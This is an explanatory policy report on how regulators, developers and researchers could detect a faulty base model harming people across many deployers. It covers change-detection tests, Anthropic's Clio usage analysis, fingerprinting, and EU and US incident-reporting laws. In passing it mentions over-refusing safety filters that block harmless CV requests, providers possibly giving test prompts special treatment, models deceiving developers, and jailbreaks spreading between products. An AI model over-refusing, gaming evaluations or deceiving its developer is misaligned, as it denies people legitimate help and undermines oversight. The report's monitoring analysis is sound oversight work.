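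Press reports and the state's records were unlikely to match closely, since journalists write about deaths and novelties while the state also counts minor bumps. But someone monitoring AI products would usually have only press reports. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know an industry can still learn from them. By reading the reports, they identified when a major company began and stopped operating in California, without using the state's data.

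California also collects data on miles driven, so the team could calculate a rate. The number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though this could be due to chance. Most AI products have no public equivalent of miles driven. For deepfakes, the team had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked eight tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study grouped incidents by type of system and not by base model, so it doesn't test whether reporting ratios would find a faulty model.

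### Sending the same test cases to many products

Regular testing could reveal a faulty update before anyone complains. A tester might choose 200 questions with known answers, send them to 50 products every day, and look for questions that several products answered correctly one day and wrongly the next. If those products share a base model, a change to that model is the most likely cause.

The tester has to allow for coincidences. Suppose each product has a 1% chance per day of newly failing any given question, independently of the others. If the alarm goes off whenever five products newly fail the same question on the same day, it will give false alarms about once a month, because it checks 200 questions every day. Raising the threshold to eight products reduces false alarms to less than one a century.

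Repeating the same questions over time largely avoids the problem of shared difficulty, because each question stays equally hard. But it can't detect faults that were already present at the first test, and the tester has to have thought of the right questions. The tests also need to be frequent. The commercial recognition services that Toups and colleagues studied were tested on the same cases only once a year. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI removed within five days, could appear and be removed between two annual tests.

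So far, researchers have mostly tested ways to detect that a model has changed at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the method compares the averages from 24 hourly requests with those from the next 24. In laboratory tests on small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

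Hourly checks of a model with this method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses where software can reach a hosted model) and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two appeared in both the free and the paid version of a model, so the method can catch simultaneous changes. The researchers could not establish what had happened in any of the cases they asked about. Two providers did not reply, and two others said they could not share details.

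A detected change may be harmless, such as a move to different hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, returned the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text, because it finds prompts for which a tiny change in the model greatly alters its answers. This method was tested on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that software developers share the cost of such checks through community-run observatories. An observatory could run the cheap method every hour and send the 200 questions only after detecting a change.

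Endpoints are easier to test than finished products. Anyone can question a bank's public chatbot, but outsiders usually can't submit test cases to a hospital's note-taking software or a lender's scoring system. Deployers would have to run those tests themselves and share the results. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also give them special treatment, though Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would discourage this.

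### Analysing usage at the developer

Developers of hosted models can see requests from many deployers, but there are too many for staff to read, and reading them would invade people's privacy. Anthropic built a system called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, that has a language model do the reading (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

In Clio, a model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the summaries and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost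 about $49.

Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which the company banned. Another group of accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. A jailbreak spreading from one deployer to the next could produce a similar pattern.

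The system also found errors in Anthropic's own safety filters, which often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs. If such a filter screened requests to every recruitment product built on a model, each deployer might see a few puzzling refusals, but the developer could see the refusals across all the products.

Anthropic does not apply the minimum group sizes in these safety investigations, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The investigations also cover some traffic from other companies' software. Research for publication has stricter limits. In a pilot that began in February 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the pilot included no data from business or API customers. The pilot therefore left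 out most of the deployers whose shared failures an outside researcher would want to find.

Anthropic (2026) now reports monthly figures for its API separately from those for chat. The API figures help show how deployers' software uses the model, but monthly totals can't reveal whether several deployers failed the same person.

Privacy rules that exclude small groups of conversations can also hide a fault. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 will contain about 25 cases. A minimum group size of 50 would exclude them all, even if the fault occurred thousands of times a day across the whole service. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but make rare faults harder to find.

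Clio's privacy protection is incomplete. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. A privacy team at Imperial College London had failed to identify any user from the pilot's published results, and Anthropic considers attacks of this kind impractical against its real system. *Urania* (2025) instead offers differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. The guarantee covers only one conversation at a time, so people with many conversations have weaker protection, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out.

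The summaries can also mislead. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a problem even where there was none. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable" so that the results don't exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups tried their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

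A developer could adapt this kind of analysis to look for converging output by measuring each month how similar the model's answers to different users are. It would need to compare answers to similar requests, because answers also become more alike when more people ask for the same thing. The developer still wouldn't know how much of the text people kept. A publisher or online platform could compare finished work with work from before the model's release, but might not know who had used AI.

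Even complete records of conversations would not show what happened afterwards. A developer might see that a lender's software gave an applicant a low score, but not that the lender rejected the application or that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

### Copies outside the developer's view

When a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no usage records. Linking outcomes across deployers can still reveal shared failures, because it relies on the deployers' decisions rather than the developer's data. For example, two lenders can discover that they reject the same people without knowing what software the other uses. But to explain the overlap, someone has to find out which models they use.

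Reporting ratios also depend on knowing which base model each product uses, and product names can conceal this. Until someone identified Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2, an analyst would have counted complaints about the two separately, and a fault they shared might have looked like two small problems.

Testing can sometimes identify the base model behind a product when the deployer has not named it. Chauvin and colleagues describe a fingerprinting method by Pasquini and others, which sends a product a set of handwritten questions and uses the answers to work out which known model the product most resembles. The questions are meant to give the same result after small changes to a model, so the method might recognise a lightly fine-tuned copy. A tester could use such fingerprints to group public products by their likely base model. Heavy retraining could still disguise the base model,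 and outside testers could not query a copy that runs only inside a company's own network.

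## Reporting duties and access to the records

All the methods for detecting shared failures need records that companies hold and have little reason to volunteer. As of December 2026, several laws require developers, vendors or financial firms to report incidents, but none would reliably reveal a harm spread thinly over many deployers. The duty to report depends on how serious a single event is, and such a harm may involve no serious event.

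| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Vendors to national market surveillance authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
| EU AI Act, most capable base models | Developers to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
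| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms to their supervisors | Major computer incidents | First notice within 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

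A vendor here is a company that puts an AI product on the market. The AI Act calls such a company the provider of an AI system. A bank that builds its own lending software can be both a vendor and a deployer.

### Serious incidents in the EU

High-risk products under the AI Act include software for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Their vendors must report deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deployers must alert the vendor to such incidents immediately, which means within 24 hours according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

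This duty formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Days earlier, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that determine which products are high-risk, so the reporting duty has practically nothing to apply to until they take effect. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

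Products already on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Hiring software launched in 2026 could stay exempt for years. Its base model may change several times, so the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model version as a significant change to the product.

Once the duty takes effect, causation will be hard to prove. Under the draft guidance, wrong classifications and drops in accuracy can count as incidents, but the vendor must report one only if it caused, or probably caused, serious harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a faulty update raises the errors at each of 200 hospitals from 50 a month to 52. The update causes 400 extra errors a month in total, but the chance that it caused any particular error is only 2 in 52, or about 4%, so nobody could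 say that it probably caused a given patient's injury. Hospital note-taking software may not count as high-risk, but the same difficulty would arise with any product whose error rate rises slightly.

The European Commission would set a separate threshold for breaches of fundamental rights, requiring reports only of those that significantly interfere with these rights "on a large scale", such as recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. If ten vendors build hiring products on one base model, and each product wrongly excludes a few hundred people from the same ethnic group, each vendor might consider its own case too small to report, and none would know about the other nine. If the people whom every product rejects share no protected characteristic, there may be no breach to report.

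The two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" may cover only some harms of this kind. Under one part of the definition, the same operator must commit the infringement in at least three EU countries at the same time, and ten separate vendors are not the same operator. Another part covers an act that harms people in at least two countries other than the one where it originated. That might include a flaw in a base model, but under the draft guidance the event must also qualify as a serious incident.

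Reports about one flawed model could also go to different authorities. Under the draft guidance, financial firms would report most incidents under DORA, and energy and water companies under laws on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Their AI Act reports would cover only breaches of fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments send reports on high-risk products straight to the AI Office mainly when the same company or group makes both the model and the product. If independent vendors build on the model, their reports go to national authorities.

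Those authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could compare the reports. This would help it notice a flaw that caused one death in each of five countries, but not the hospitals' extra errors, because nobody would have reported them.

### Duties on the base model's developer

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk could cover harm across deployers, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, and the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can designate others, and one criterion is whether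 a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small model with a common flaw may escape these duties, and the pymetrics models would escape them because they were not general-purpose models.

Developers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. They can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, and the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying duties began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

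Some of the code's commitments are suited to harms that grow with adoption. Companies that sign it agree to keep monitoring a model after release, to consider the software that others may build it into, and to take current adoption rates into account when identifying risks. They also agree to review their safety framework if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model suggests that their own model is unsafe. A developer that followed this last commitment closely might investigate after a rival's model failed.

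According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the code, developers must also watch news reports, research and incident databases for incidents, and give downstream companies and users a clear way to report problems. After an initial report to the authorities, they must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If 150 deployers complained about the same small fault, the developer could be the first to see the pattern. It would have to tell the AI Office only if the fault amounted to a serious incident, and the AI Act defines that term for products, not models. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives developers some leeway. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.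 It doesn't name the repeated rejection of the same job applicants, though a developer could add that to its own list.

### State laws and a federal pledge

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of critical safety incident: injuries or deaths resulting from someone stealing or tampering with a model's parameters, injuries or deaths resulting from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

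Suppose a model's errors cost 1,000 deployers $1.2 million each. The total is $1.2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that these were 1,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. Even if a court treated them as one incident, ordinary errors would not qualify, because the damage must come from particular causes, such as help with making weapons or an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but the same definition applies to their reports.

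New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline but a similar focus on severe harm from the most advanced models. Both laws could face federal challenges, since a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge could bring more outside scrutiny of developers, but it does not require anyone to report what happens at deployers.

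### Suppliers to the financial sector

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to addressing shared dependence. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and make it available to supervisors. EU authorities use these registers to choose critical suppliers for direct oversight. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

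The registers can therefore reveal concentration risk before anything fails. They are much less useful for detecting shared errors, because a contract for cloud services doesn't show which model a bank uses or whether the model helps decide who gets a loan.

DORA's detailed rules also require a firm to treat small incidents as one major incident if at least two with the same apparent cause occur within six months and together they meet the criteria. The rule only combines incidents at the same firm, so if 50 banks each had one small incident with the same cause, none would have to report it. A supervisor could close part of this gap by applying the same test across firms, but it would first have to collect reports of the small incidents.

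Cecchetti and colleagues argue that current AI rules, including the AI Act, concentrate on protecting individuals and sheltering firms from legal liability. They conclude that such rules may not go far enough against systemic risk.

### Who can see what

Even without any reporting threshold, nobody would have a complete account to report.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
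|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Requests and answers from many deployers, within contract and privacy limits | Decisions and outcomes; downloaded copies of its models |
| Deployer | Its own decisions and some of their results | Other deployers' decisions; sometimes which model it uses |
| Vendor with many customers | Scores for the same person at several deployers | The final decision, and whether it was right |
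| Person affected | Their own result | Which model was involved, and who else it affected |

Vendors may be the best source of hiring records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* notes that as of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Other research designs leave gaps, according to the study, because experiments with invented applicants can't show how employers reach their decisions, and an audit of a model on its own can't show what happens to real applicants.

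The pymetrics researchers avoided these problems through a data agreement. They kept control of the study's design, analysis and interpretation, and pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research. In return, they agreed not to disclose the company's proprietary information. They discussed their data-cleaning choices with pymetrics's data scientists, which probably helped them avoid misreading the records. An earlier outside audit, which pymetrics funded, inspected only seven models.

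Access under the agreement ended on 31 December 2025, almost six months before the study was published at a conference in June 2026, so the researchers may be unable to run new checks that readers suggest. Pymetrics also took part voluntarily. If vendors that expect bad results refuse such requests, published studies will make the industry look better than it is.

### Evaluators inside the developers

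In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

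The published terms neither assign METR to study effects across deployers nor forbid it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing the evaluators' role as checking that the company keeps to its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of its models and training. The reported incidents could include a fault that appears at many deployers, but the other tasks concern Anthropic and its models.

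If METR found the same fault at 40 banks, Anthropic might be able to remove the banks' names as customer data, though METR could presumably still publish the number of banks. Evaluators would also need data from the deployers to study outcomes, such as which applicants the banks rejected.

Gyges doubts that METR can act as a check on Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. These are good reasons not to replace a regulator with embedded evaluators. They matter less for counting how many deployers a known fault reached, since a regulator with legal powers could later check the count.

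Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors. Each has an agreed scope, which determines how freely they can study deployers.

### A register of models in use

A register of which products use which base model and version would be the most direct way to reveal shared dependence. DORA shows that regulators can run a similar register for suppliers. From December 2027, vendors of high-risk products such as hiring software will need written agreements with the suppliers of any models in those products, so they will have to know who those suppliers are. The EU's planned public database of high-risk products has no field for the base model, but adding one would be a modest change. Cecchetti and colleagues propose labels showing how financial products use AI, which could serve a similar purpose if they included the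 model's name.

The obvious objection is the cost of keeping the register current, because products change models often and annual entries would soon be out of date. For hosted models, regulators could get much of the information from a few developers, whose billing records show which customers use which version. Deployers would have to declare open-weight models themselves. Limiting the register to uses such as medicine, lending and hiring would spare most small businesses.

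Vendors may also regard their choice of model as a trade secret. They could file it confidentially, and the regulator could publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of lenders that use each model. The choice may be hard to keep secret, since an outsider identified the base model of Cursor's Composer 2 within hours of its launch.

Security is a harder problem, because an attacker with a working jailbreak could use the register as a list of targets. Publishing only totals or keeping separate registers for different industries would reduce this danger, but someone could still steal the full list. The benefit probably justifies the risk for hospitals and banks, where a regulator urgently needs to know whom to warn about a flaw, but this is much less clear for a shop's chatbot.

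### Sharing small incidents

A shared incident database would need a lower reporting threshold than today's laws set. EU medical device law offers a precedent by requiring manufacturers to report both serious incidents and statistically significant increases in certain less serious ones. A similar rule for AI vendors could reveal the hospitals' extra errors if the hospitals passed their monthly counts to the vendor.

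Requiring a separate report for every error would be burdensome. If 10,000 deployers each found 50 minor errors a month, they would file 500,000 reports. Each could instead send a short monthly summary with the number of errors of each type and the model version involved. Distinctive faults may need even less reporting. If one appeared at 150 deployers and only 5% reported it, the database would still receive seven or eight reports about the same model.

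Companies may fear that a report will lead to a lawsuit. Signatories of the European Commission's code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code is voluntary, though, so it doesn't bind courts. US aviation offers stronger protection. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects reports of safety problems and removes names before sharing them. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. An AI database could work the same way, though people harmed by a product would still need a separate route to compensation.

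The code also gives a reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. It warns that information about the events leading to an incident is often dispersed and may have been lost or overwritten by the time the developer hears of the incident. A deployer that doesn't log which model version was behind each decision may be unable to determine this a year later.

The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for vendors' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Under the AI Act, monitoring should already cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU could use the template to ask vendors to record the base model's version and a count of minor errors.

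### Access for researchers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* calls for new ways for independent researchers to study hiring software. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a way to study very large online platforms and search engines. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and data security before ordering the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but it can't refuse just because the findings might embarrass it. A similar rule for hiring and lending software would let researchers get data without having to find a willing vendor.

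Privacy is the strongest objection, because researchers must link records about the same person from several companies. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but someone who knows where a person applied might still recognise them. A secure facility that lets researchers run calculations without taking records away would reduce the risk further, but it would make research slower and more expensive.

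The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when other data would not be enough, but they bar other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Two lenders could each check their own decisions for ethnic bias, but this provision would not let them pool the data to see whether the applicants they both reject come mostly from one group. They could still count those applicants without recording ethnicity, if general data protection law allowed them to match their records.

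Under the European Union's amended rules, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act. They ask the market surveillance authority, which must request missing documents from the vendor or deployer where necessary. An equality body could use this power to compare documents from several hiring vendors, but only for a reason connected to its mandate. Documents about how each product works would also not show which applicants all the products had rejected.
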